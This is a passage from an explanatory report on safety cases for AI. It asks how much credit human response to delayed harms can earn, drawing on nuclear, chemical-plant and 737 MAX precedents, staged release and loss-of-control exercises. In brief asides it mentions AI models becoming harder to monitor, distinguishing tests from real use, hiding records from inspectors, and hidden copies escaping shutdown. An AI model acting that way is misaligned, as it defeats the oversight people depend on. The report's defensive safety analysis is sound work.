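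Growing use of AI adds to the same workload. If conversations increase tenfold and the error rates stay the same, the company needs about 55 reviewers and misses about 110 harmful conversations a day. AI agents add more work because a single task can produce a long record of actions for someone to check. Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to keep monitors sensitive without overwhelming people with alerts.

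Language models can also help after detection. Researchers have used them to suggest possible causes from incident reports, which could shorten the time needed to confirm a problem. But faster analysis doesn't shorten the later stages. If a company takes three days to find the cause of a fault and 27 days to agree on a fix and introduce it, an instant diagnosis reduces the total from 30 days to 27.

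Monitoring may also become less effective as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about similar reports. If an annual audit's chance of catching a problem fell from 50% to 25% as a result, the average delay before detection would rise from 18 months to 42. Bringing it back to 18 months would require an audit about every five months.

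## Deciding how much a safety guarantee may count on human response

Incident records can't yet supply a value for u, the chance that society fails to contain a delayed harm, but a safety case that relies on human response needs one. Engineers in nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation have long had to choose similar figures for operators and pilots. In a safety case, *credit* is the reduction in estimated risk that the writer may claim for a protective measure. If people fail to stop a harm one time in ten, u is 0.1 and the writer may claim a tenfold reduction in risk. If nobody can show that people would ever stop the harm, u is 1 and the writer may claim no credit.

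### Nuclear power: no credit in the first minutes

When something breaks in a nuclear plant, the operators have to work out what happened before they can do anything useful. Safety analysts therefore often assume that the operators do nothing for a fixed period, during which automatic systems must keep the reactor safe. In South Korea, analyses for a construction or operating licence set this period at 30 minutes for accidents other than a loss of coolant. The operators would probably act sooner, but the analysis doesn't depend on their doing so.

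The American standard for operator response times at nuclear plants is ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its first version, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gave engineers a way to decide whether operators could perform a safety action or the plant had to perform it automatically. The required time depends on the category of accident, and some engineers consider a flat 30 minutes too cautious for more frequent accidents. According to GlobalSpec's summary of an older edition, the times are the minimum that a plant's design must allow before anyone may claim credit for an operator's action. They don't predict how fast operators will act. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and keep track of these times.

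Nuclear plant owners have sometimes counted on operators more than their evidence justified. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two cases, including one at the Salem plant. Operators there had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new source of water before a storage tank ran low. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. In the worst case, a valve would fail to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so the owner tested crews only on an easier version of the task. The owner also left plausible mistakes out of the analysis.

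At the Prairie Island plant, a test showed that an emergency pipe might supply too little cooling water after an earthquake. The owner planned for operators to shut off less important equipment to save water. To show that they would have time, it assumed that a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action. Someone writing a safety case for the nursery AI could similarly make it appear that people have more time to respond, by assuming without evidence that the tree disease doubles every month instead of every week.

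Before allowing credit for an operator action, the NRC typically checks what the operators must do, how they will know it is needed, and whether they have the training, equipment and written instructions to do it. It also checks whether they can physically reach the controls and how long they would need to recover from a mistake. Its guidance on fires distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. One successful drill is enough to show that an action is feasible, but it takes many more to show that the action is reliable, meaning that people will nearly always manage it.

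Even good operators are less dependable than machines at this kind of task. For a cost estimate described in the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency's staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These were rough assumptions, and the staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change their cost-benefit score by a factor of ten to a hundred.

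In 1995 an advisory committee told the NRC not to settle the question of operator actions by endorsing the time standard, because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, on the grounds that better training and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

### Chemical plants: a tenfold credit, with conditions

Many chemical companies use *layer of protection analysis*, which Kosmowski (2009) describes as a simplified risk analysis of defined accident scenarios. Analysts estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails. Suppose a faulty valve would overfill a tank once every ten years. The operator who is supposed to respond to an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic cut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows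 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 times per year, or once in 10,000 years.

The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives a failure probability of one in ten for an alarm with an operator's response, provided the alarm shares no relevant hardware with the cause of the problem. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* requires any protection layer to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. For an operator, this means that the alarm points to a particular danger with a particular remedy, someone can test the response, the cause of the danger does not also disable the response, and the operator nearly always succeeds.

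A worked example from the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, shows how strict the independence condition is. A plant draws liquid from several tanks, and an operator has to switch tanks before one runs low. In analyzing a failure to switch in time, the analysts gave no credit for the ordinary level gauge and its alarm, because the operator was already supposed to be using that gauge, so it was part of the cause. They thought a second alarm from separate sensors might count, since it would leave more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. They also recommended describing the operator's response in a trouble-shooting guide.

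Operators also need enough time and the physical ability to act. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) points out that operators are almost always doing something else when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the plant will be in. The French industrial-safety institute INERIS assesses human safety measures for independence, feasibility and response time. Stack and Delanoy developed the method in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* at Dow Chemical because safety teams often struggled to tell whether they were giving operators the right credit.

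The nursery AI would meet its weekly limit only if the plant-health agency failed in no more than 1.8% of cases, so a tenfold credit for the agency's response would not be enough. If the agency failed in 10% of cases, the designers would have to reduce the weekly chance of a delayed harm from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,500.

### The four seconds assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

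Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. This followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which allowed one second to recognise an emergency and three to react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree in four seconds. Bellamy (2019) reported that a joint review by several countries' aviation authorities found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

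Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing mentioned the danger of such a slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but apparently nobody at the company told the FAA.

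In 2016 Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would reach the new limit in just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed or validated its assumptions as the design changed. Boeing had removed information about MCAS from the draft flight crew manual.

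The pilots on the two flights faced a more confusing situation than the one Boeing had tested. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the difference in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabilizer but not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, the failure that moved the stabilizer also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and produced alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. These extra warnings made it harder for the pilots to see which response was right.

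On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer, and landed safely, so the correct response was possible but not reliable. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also appear to have switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was later on again, and MCAS then made its final push.

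The assumption of a quick response also affected the aircraft's design. The four-second figure helped place an MCAS failure in the less severe "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. In that category, Boeing did not have to give MCAS redundant features such as a second sensor input. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had therefore relied on an unsupported claim about people instead of a physical safeguard. It later acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, CBS News reported.

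The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted manufacturers of other large American aircraft to do the same, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require that aircraft have them.

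Progress has been slow. In 2024, advisers to the FAA called its guidance on cockpit alerts "woefully out of date", and the agency agreed (FAA, 2024). That October, advisers were still urging it to begin the necessary research as soon as possible (FAA, 2024). Manufacturers have done some of the work themselves. In December 2025, GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, an industry body, published a method for choosing representative pilots for tests.

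Better figures for reaction times already existed when Boeing designed the 737 MAX. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, review simulator studies from the early 1980s that suggested allowing 8 to 11 seconds for an alert that needs immediate action. In a later study, an automatic system unexpectedly levelled the aircraft during a descent. Only 7 of 16 pilots assessed the situation correctly, and those seven took an average of 18 seconds to react. By contrast, pilots who had 40 seconds' warning of a possible collision responded to the final instruction in under two seconds on average. Cardosi and colleagues warn that simulator times are a best case and that nobody has a reliable way to predict how pilots will behave in real operations.

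### Six questions to ask before giving credit

These rules and failures suggest six questions about any response a guarantee relies on. A "no" can mean that the response should count for less or not at all, or that the guarantee needs to be narrower.

| Question | What follows from a "no" |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a named responder? | Zero credit |
| Is there a signal while the harm is still below its tolerable size? | Zero credit, or a claim limited to harms that produce a signal |
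| Is the time allowance longer than a pessimistic response latency? | A claim limited to slower harms or a larger tolerable size; otherwise zero credit |
| Does the responder have the authority and means to stop the harm? | Zero credit until they have both |
| Is the response independent of the AI and of anything that fails with it? | Partial credit if they share some failures, zero if the AI could disable the response |
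| Has anyone exercised the response? | Partial credit if there are comparable real cases, otherwise zero |

The responder has to be a particular body that has accepted the task, as in the nursery contract. It also needs both the authority and the means to respond. A plant-health agency might have enough inspectors but no right to enter private land, or it might have that right but only two inspectors for the whole country.

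The more credit a safety case gives to human response, the more pessimistic its estimate of response latency should be. For a tenfold credit, no more than one response in ten may arrive late. In the earlier example, where the median response takes ten days, this means allowing at least 36 days. A hundredfold credit would require about 102 days, and allowing only 20 days would limit the credit to about fourfold.

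Failures shared by the verifier and the agency reduce the agency's credit. Suppose the agency normally fails in 10% of cases, but 20% of the infections that pass the verifier are of a kind its inspectors can't recognise either, because both use the same list of diseases. The agency fails in all of those cases and in 10% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Its credit falls from tenfold to less than fourfold. If the AI system could delay the inspectors or hide records from them, even this much credit would be too generous, because the response might fail exactly when people needed it.

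Drills can justify a large credit for human response only if there are many of them. An agency that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in five drills out of five, so five successes show only that the failure rate is at most 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That supports a credit of about twofold. A tenfold credit would require 29 successes in a row, and the 1.8% failure rate needed to meet the nursery AI's weekly limit would require 165. The drills also have to resemble the real event, with incomplete information and other work going on, unlike the tests at Boeing and Salem.

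A response needs all six conditions, so a strong answer to one question can't make up for a "no" to another. Assessors should also ask the questions again whenever the AI system or the responder changes. Boeing's assumption became more dangerous once MCAS could move the stabilizer further, and a safety guarantee can't count on an agency as much after the agency loses half its staff.

### The test applied to five harms

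| | Visible outbreak | Silent outbreak | Market crash | Bank run | Institutional decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named responder? | Yes, the health agency | Yes, the health agency | Yes, the exchange | Partly: supervisors, but nobody had promised a rescue in 2023 | Usually no |
| Signal below tolerable size? | Yes, if doctors recognise early cases | No, unless monitoring finds it | Yes, falling prices | Yes, in the slow stage | Disputed |
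| Enough time? | Only if it spreads slowly; COVID-19 allowed 2.8 days and the response took 23 | Not if it spreads fast; 33 days at most, against 100 or more for a vaccine | Yes for an automatic pause, no for people | No; the run took two days, and 16 months of supervision had not prevented it | Unknown; official recognition took 4 to 20 years in three scandals |
| Authority and means? | Usually | Doubtful while nobody is ill | Yes, within its own market | Yes to close a bank, but usually only once it has failed | They may be shrinking |
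| Independent? | Mostly | Mostly | Partly; an AI trader could learn the trigger | Doubtful if everyone uses the same AI models | No, the decay weakens the responders |
| Exercised? | Yes, in real outbreaks | Hardly | Yes, in 2010 | Once, as an improvised rescue | Only in particular scandals |
| Credit | Up to tenfold, within stated limits | Zero, or a narrow claim for slow infections in monitored cities | Partial, for sudden falls in the covered market | Zero | Zero |

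The visible outbreak gets the most credit, but only within the limits stated in its contract for contagiousness, spread without symptoms and the number of people already infected. In the central scenario of Hellewell and colleagues, control measures fail 11% of the time, which corresponds to a ninefold credit. The same measures would get almost no credit for an outbreak as large as Wuhan's was when the authorities recognised it.

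In the market crash, the safeguard was the exchange's automatic trading pause. A safety case should treat that pause as equipment with its own failure rate, and give no credit to the officials who investigate afterwards. It would also have to show that the AI system could not profit from triggering the pause.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows why counting favourable answers would be a mistake. The bank's supervisors had both a warning and legal powers, but they did not act in time. A safety guarantee could rely to some extent on an automatic lending facility with published terms to limit the run's spread to other banks, but not to save the first one.

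Institutional decay gets the least favourable answers even though it is the slowest of the five harms. A long delay before the damage becomes severe doesn't count as time to respond if nobody can measure how far the decay has gone. A narrower claim, covering one kind of error at one agency, might still earn credit. For example, the benefits agency could pay an outside team to decide a sample of applications by hand every month, and promise to suspend the AI system if the team's decisions differed from the system's too often.

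### Is society too different from a control room?

One could object that these rules do not suit society. Engineers wrote them for trained operators in a familiar plant, with alarms and instructions designed for possible accidents. A society has no control room, and its members can do things that no procedure describes. For example, officials devised the rescue of March 2023 in a weekend, and it would not have met these rules a week earlier.

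Most of the differences between society and trained operators are reasons to give society less credit. Operators and pilots practise on simulators, and their alarms are meant to tell them what is wrong. Even so, chemical engineers usually assume that an operator fails one time in ten, and trained pilots could not save two 737 MAX aircraft. A health ministry or court facing an unfamiliar harm may have no alarm, instructions or practice. A tenfold credit is therefore better used as an upper limit for society than as a starting point.

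One advantage society has over a control room is that it often has more time. The NRC's staff assumed that operators would fail a tenth as often once the stressful early period of an accident was over. But those operators would already know about the accident, whereas much of the extra time may pass before anyone recognises a delayed harm. In the Horizon scandal, years also passed after people had raised the alarm, because the organisation responsible rejected their warnings.

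The other advantage is that many people might respond. Suppose five bodies each have a 30% chance of stopping an outbreak. If they act independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or 17%. But if all of them wait for the same laboratory to confirm the infection, and the laboratory misses it half the time, the chance that all five fail rises to 58%. A safety case can count several responders only if it shows that they don't depend on the same evidence or decision.

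Zero credit means only that the guarantee must hold without any human response. It does not mean that nobody will respond, just as the 30-minute rule does not mean that nuclear operators sit idle for half an hour. Officials may well improvise another rescue, and governments should keep funding the agencies that might need to.

The test can still be too strict for minor harms. A system that sends out slightly inaccurate bus timetables does not need 29 successful drills. The NRC made a similar allowance when it let one plant add manual steps to its post-accident sampling system, because a mistake in those steps would have had a negligible effect on the accident's consequences. For harms that could kill many people, a designer who wants to claim more than the test allows should have to produce measured response times. Even the tenfold figure comes from chemical plants, and a health agency's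 record may not support it.

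## What to do when the response cannot be relied on

When a developer can claim no credit for human response in a safety case, u is 1 and the end-to-end bound becomes e + q, the proved risk plus the chance that a delayed harm leaves the verification window. With the earlier figures, the nursery AI would then meet its weekly limit only if q fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 55,000. A developer who can't show that can narrow the claim, limit exposure, release the system in stages, arrange automatic stops or refuse to deploy it. Narrowing the claim is the mildest option, and refusing to deploy is the most drastic. Governments can also try to strengthen society's response, but that mostly helps later safety cases.

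### Narrowing the claim and limiting exposure

The nursery AI's developer could write on the certificate that it covers only damage within seven days and that nobody has assessed later damage. This wouldn't save any trees, but landowners and regulators would know to ask for more protection. The main drawback is that some customers may not want a system with such a certificate.

A limit on exposure reduces the harm itself, and it works best when it caps the number of potential victims. Suppose the nursery chain kept all new saplings in sealed glasshouses until any infection would have shown, and never held more than 10,000 trees there. An outbreak could then infect at most 10,000 trees, even if nobody noticed it. The cap has to cover all the glasshouses combined, because they share a supplier and could all receive infected saplings in the same week.

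Capping only the initial size of a harm gives less protection, because the harm can still grow. If a disease doubles every four weeks and the plant-health agency takes 30 weeks to stop it, the outbreak grows about 180-fold, so the chain could let in 55 infected saplings and stay within the limit. If the disease doubles every two weeks, the outbreak grows more than 32,000-fold, and even one infected sapling would exceed the limit. This kind of cap also depends on the agency stopping the growth by week 30, so it suits a response that is slow but dependable.

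Exposure limits cost money because they also restrict useful activity. Knight Capital's $2 million position limit would have prevented most of its loss if software had enforced it, but the firm could not then have taken larger positions on purpose.

### What a staged release can prove

In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small group, waits, and expands the group only if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose 10,000 monitored users try a system and none suffers a serious harm. This puts an upper limit on the rate of serious harm. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000 users, the chance of seeing no serious harm would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* because the limit is about three divided by the number of users.

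At a rate of 3 in 10,000, 3,000 people could still be harmed if the developer then released the system to 10 million. Expanding to 100,000 users instead would put about 30 at risk. If that stage also passed without a harm, the limit would fall to 3 in 100,000, and a release to one million would again put about 30 at risk.

The calculation covers only harms whose delay plus detection latency is shorter than the waiting period. More generally, if s is the share of harms that someone would have recognised by the end of the wait:

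highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (number of users × s)

If only 30% of harms would have come to light by then, the limit rises from 3 to 10 in 10,000. If none would have, the trial provides no limit. If a disease shows no symptoms for 12 weeks and takes another four to identify, each stage requires a wait of at least 16 weeks, so three stages require at least 48. A one-month trial of a companion chatbot would have revealed little about harms that developed over many months of conversation.

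The developer can't know s for a harm that nobody has imagined, so an honest claim has to include the waiting period. The early users also need to resemble the later ones, because a trial with adult volunteers, for example, provides little evidence about lonely teenagers.

Staged release suits harms that affect only the individual user. If one user could start an epidemic, even a rate of one in 10 million might be too high, and ruling out a rate that high would require monitoring 30 million users. Staged release also works poorly for a system that exists in only one copy. To show that the nursery AI's q was below one in 55,000 per week, its developer would need about 165,000 weeks (more than 3,000 years) without a delayed harm.

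A small release can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, warns that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Automatic stops and refusal

An automatic stop, which works like a stock market's circuit breaker, has to respond to an early sign of harm. A laboratory test could block each infected batch before the lorries leave, whereas switching off the nursery AI when trees die in week 13 is too late. The drawback is false alarms. If the chain ships 2,000 batches a week and the test wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, it will hold up about 20 healthy batches every week.

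Stops and staged releases depend on the developer keeping control of the system. The developer loses that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues explain that nobody can then withdraw every copy. People who have already downloaded the files can keep using them even if websites remove them. A developer who relies on either method therefore has to keep the weights private at least until the harms would have appeared. In the meantime, outside researchers can't examine the model as closely, and people can't run it on their own computers to protect private data or adapt it to a minority language.

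Refusing to release the system is the remaining option when nobody can establish a low enough upper bound on q and no limit on exposure would keep the harm tolerable. Refusal gives up all of the system's benefits, which may include protection against other dangers. Withholding a model that knows virology, for example, might hinder terrorists but also scientists working on vaccines. If a competitor releases a similar system, refusal may not prevent the harm.

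### Three arguments for strengthening society's response

One of the main arguments for preparing society is that someone else will probably release a similar system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, controls on what developers build and release become harder to enforce. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to *adapt*, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it.

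"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write e-mails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such e-mails and by limiting who has access to sensitive files. A remedy reduces the damage if the criminal gets in anyway. For example, the company can plant misleading documents among the real ones in advance. The response assumption in a safety case mostly concerns remedies, because it applies to harm that has already started.

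Adaptation follows a three-step cycle. People identify and assess the risks, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked, using the results in the next round. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this well. They acknowledge that knowing about a risk isn't enough, since measures against smoking took decades to introduce after people widely understood its effects. AI's effects are often more indirect than smoking's, and some damage may become permanent before the first cycle is complete. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it gives society more time to adapt.

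Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the most capable AI models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner calls the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and help power companies improve their computer security.

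Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping the newest models private, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that freely available models were less than a year behind the best private ones. If the lag were six months and a defence took 18 months to install, researchers would have to predict the capability a year before any model had it for the defence to be ready in time.

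Toner doubts that this strategy would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived together. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience means preparing before a harm occurs so that it does less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think precaution doesn't work well because the risks of AI are too hard to identify before deployment. They also object to *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it can fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

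"AI as Normal Technology" sorts the measures into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press, and the second builds technical expertise and government capacity. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper calls these three groups "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. The fourth group, which includes publishing model weights and encouraging competition, would help if AI remains a fairly ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so the paper recommends pursuing it cautiously. Publishing model weights conflicts directly with relying on staged release and automatic stops, since a developer can't recall a published model.

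Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because researchers have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They would presumably say the same about many estimates of q and u. This is a good reason for a safety case not to count on human response to reduce risk, but governments can still prepare for a harm without knowing its probability.

The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who believes that AI's unpredictable dangers justify unusually strong government action. It points out that society dealt with computer worms through better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. It admits that the transition was painful and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. It also admits that the US government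 has done little so far, partly because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate. A safety case can count only on what governments have already put in place, so this second admission weakens the essay's argument as a reason for a safety case to rely on society's response, though not as advice to governments.

### ARIA's change of direction

Some of the people who developed guaranteed-safe AI have turned towards resilience. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which davidad designed. Its original aim, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs.

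In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the agency had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA put most of the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on improving societal resilience.

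Ammann mainly has in mind software, hardware and infrastructure that engineers have proved secure. One early idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. On its funding page, ARIA invites teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security-critical software with machine-checked proofs while a separate team tries to break the software. One precedent is seL4, a small operating-system core that withstood sustained attack by testers in an American military research programme, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

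This kind of resilience prevents harm but does little to detect it. A verified firewall can keep an attacker out of a water company's network, but it doesn't help the company notice an attacker who got in another way, or restore the water supply afterwards. In the end-to-end bound, it could make q smaller but would leave u almost unchanged. The plan does include some work closer to detection, such as runtime monitors, and lists epidemiology as a possible application.

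### Can adaptation keep up?

Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, for example, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. There is little evidence about how well most measures work against harms from AI. Defensive tools, such as programs that find software flaws, can also help attackers.

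Funding for AI resilience is growing from a low base. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, but Bengio and colleagues consider the known investments small compared with spending on AI itself. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that spending more is in governments' own interest, because if damaging AI incidents become regular, a country's gains from AI will depend on how much is left after paying for the damage.

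A simple calculation shows how capabilities could outrun adaptation. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months and becomes widely available six months later, while each defence takes nine months to develop. If defenders can work on only one defence at a time, the first arrives three months after the capability becomes widely available, and the sixth arrives 18 months after. If they can work on all of them at once, the delay stays at three months.

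*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have a margin to spare. But a constant gap may already be unsafe.

Researchers could test the two views by attacking copies of the same sample of hospital networks every year with two AI models, one that never changes and the newest available. If the unchanged model breaks into 60% of the networks in the first year and 20% in the third, the hospitals have adapted in the sense that Bernardi and colleagues intend. But if the newest model's success rate rises from 60% to 80% over the same period, AI capabilities have still improved faster than the hospitals have adapted.

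It would also help to record when researchers first forecast each dangerous capability, when it became widely available and when most of the exposed organisations had a defence. This record would support Toner's strategy if the defences usually came before the capability was widely available, and the pessimists if they came later each time. The lack of disasters so far is weak evidence for either side. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe show only that the average rate is below about one a year.

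### Measuring a country's capacity to respond

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's preparedness before anything goes wrong. The framework has three parts. *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* is the ability to respond immediately, for example with emergency services and stocks of medicine. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures such as training security specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

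Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical attacks. They found some weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and in government agencies' computer security. They did not attempt an overall score, and they found it hard to judge whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no definition of ideal resilience and no comparable scores for other countries. Recent data were also often hard to find.

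Even a complete set of scores would not provide a value for u, because the framework mostly counts resources and policies. An agency with a large stockpile and a detailed plan may still take three weeks to act. The scores could show which countries have no basis for claiming credit, but to support a credit, someone would have to connect the scores to measured response times.

### Plans and exercises for losing control of AI

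Until recently, few people had planned what to do if an AI system escaped human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists several plans published since 2025. A July 2025 plan from RAND, an American research organisation, stresses organisational readiness and coordination among many parties. Gruetzemacher considers *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thorough and more specific.

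Gruetzemacher's plan covers cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. It begins with containment, which means cutting the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. People must then remove the threat before restoring these services, because a hidden copy of the AI could start up again. The plan calls for automatic circuit breakers when people lose control by accident, for example because many AI agents interact too quickly for people to follow. If a system deliberately resists, officials would instead escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down computing and, in the worst case, the power supply.

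A power cut on that scale could itself kill many people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance. This would reduce the damage, and officials who expected the damage to be manageable would be more willing to order a shutdown in time. The plan addresses the delay in responding, but it doesn't cover how anyone would detect or confirm the loss of control. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that some incidents could move faster than human decisions.

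RAND has rehearsed such crises in two-hour discussions. Girven reports that its team has run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Participants played senior advisers to the US president during a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

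The participants wanted very different and incompatible measures against China, terrorists and a rogue AI, so they could not choose well until they knew which was responsible. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as it had in the scenario. They wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and said the United States didn't have one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another RAND exercise, in which the proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning.

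European officials had similar difficulties. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. Nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, so the officials spent time arguing about how serious the problem was before they dealt with it. They also had to rely on the company's own account of the risks. In the second half, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the first company.

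These exercises are good at revealing missing plans and powers, but they can't show how long a real response would take. In the American scenario, the organisers waited a fixed interval and then told participants who was responsible, so the exercise couldn't measure how long investigators would need to find out. In a timed drill, organisers could measure response times by hiding signs of a simulated harm in an agency's ordinary data, without telling staff when it would start, and recording when someone recognised it and when the agency could have stopped it.
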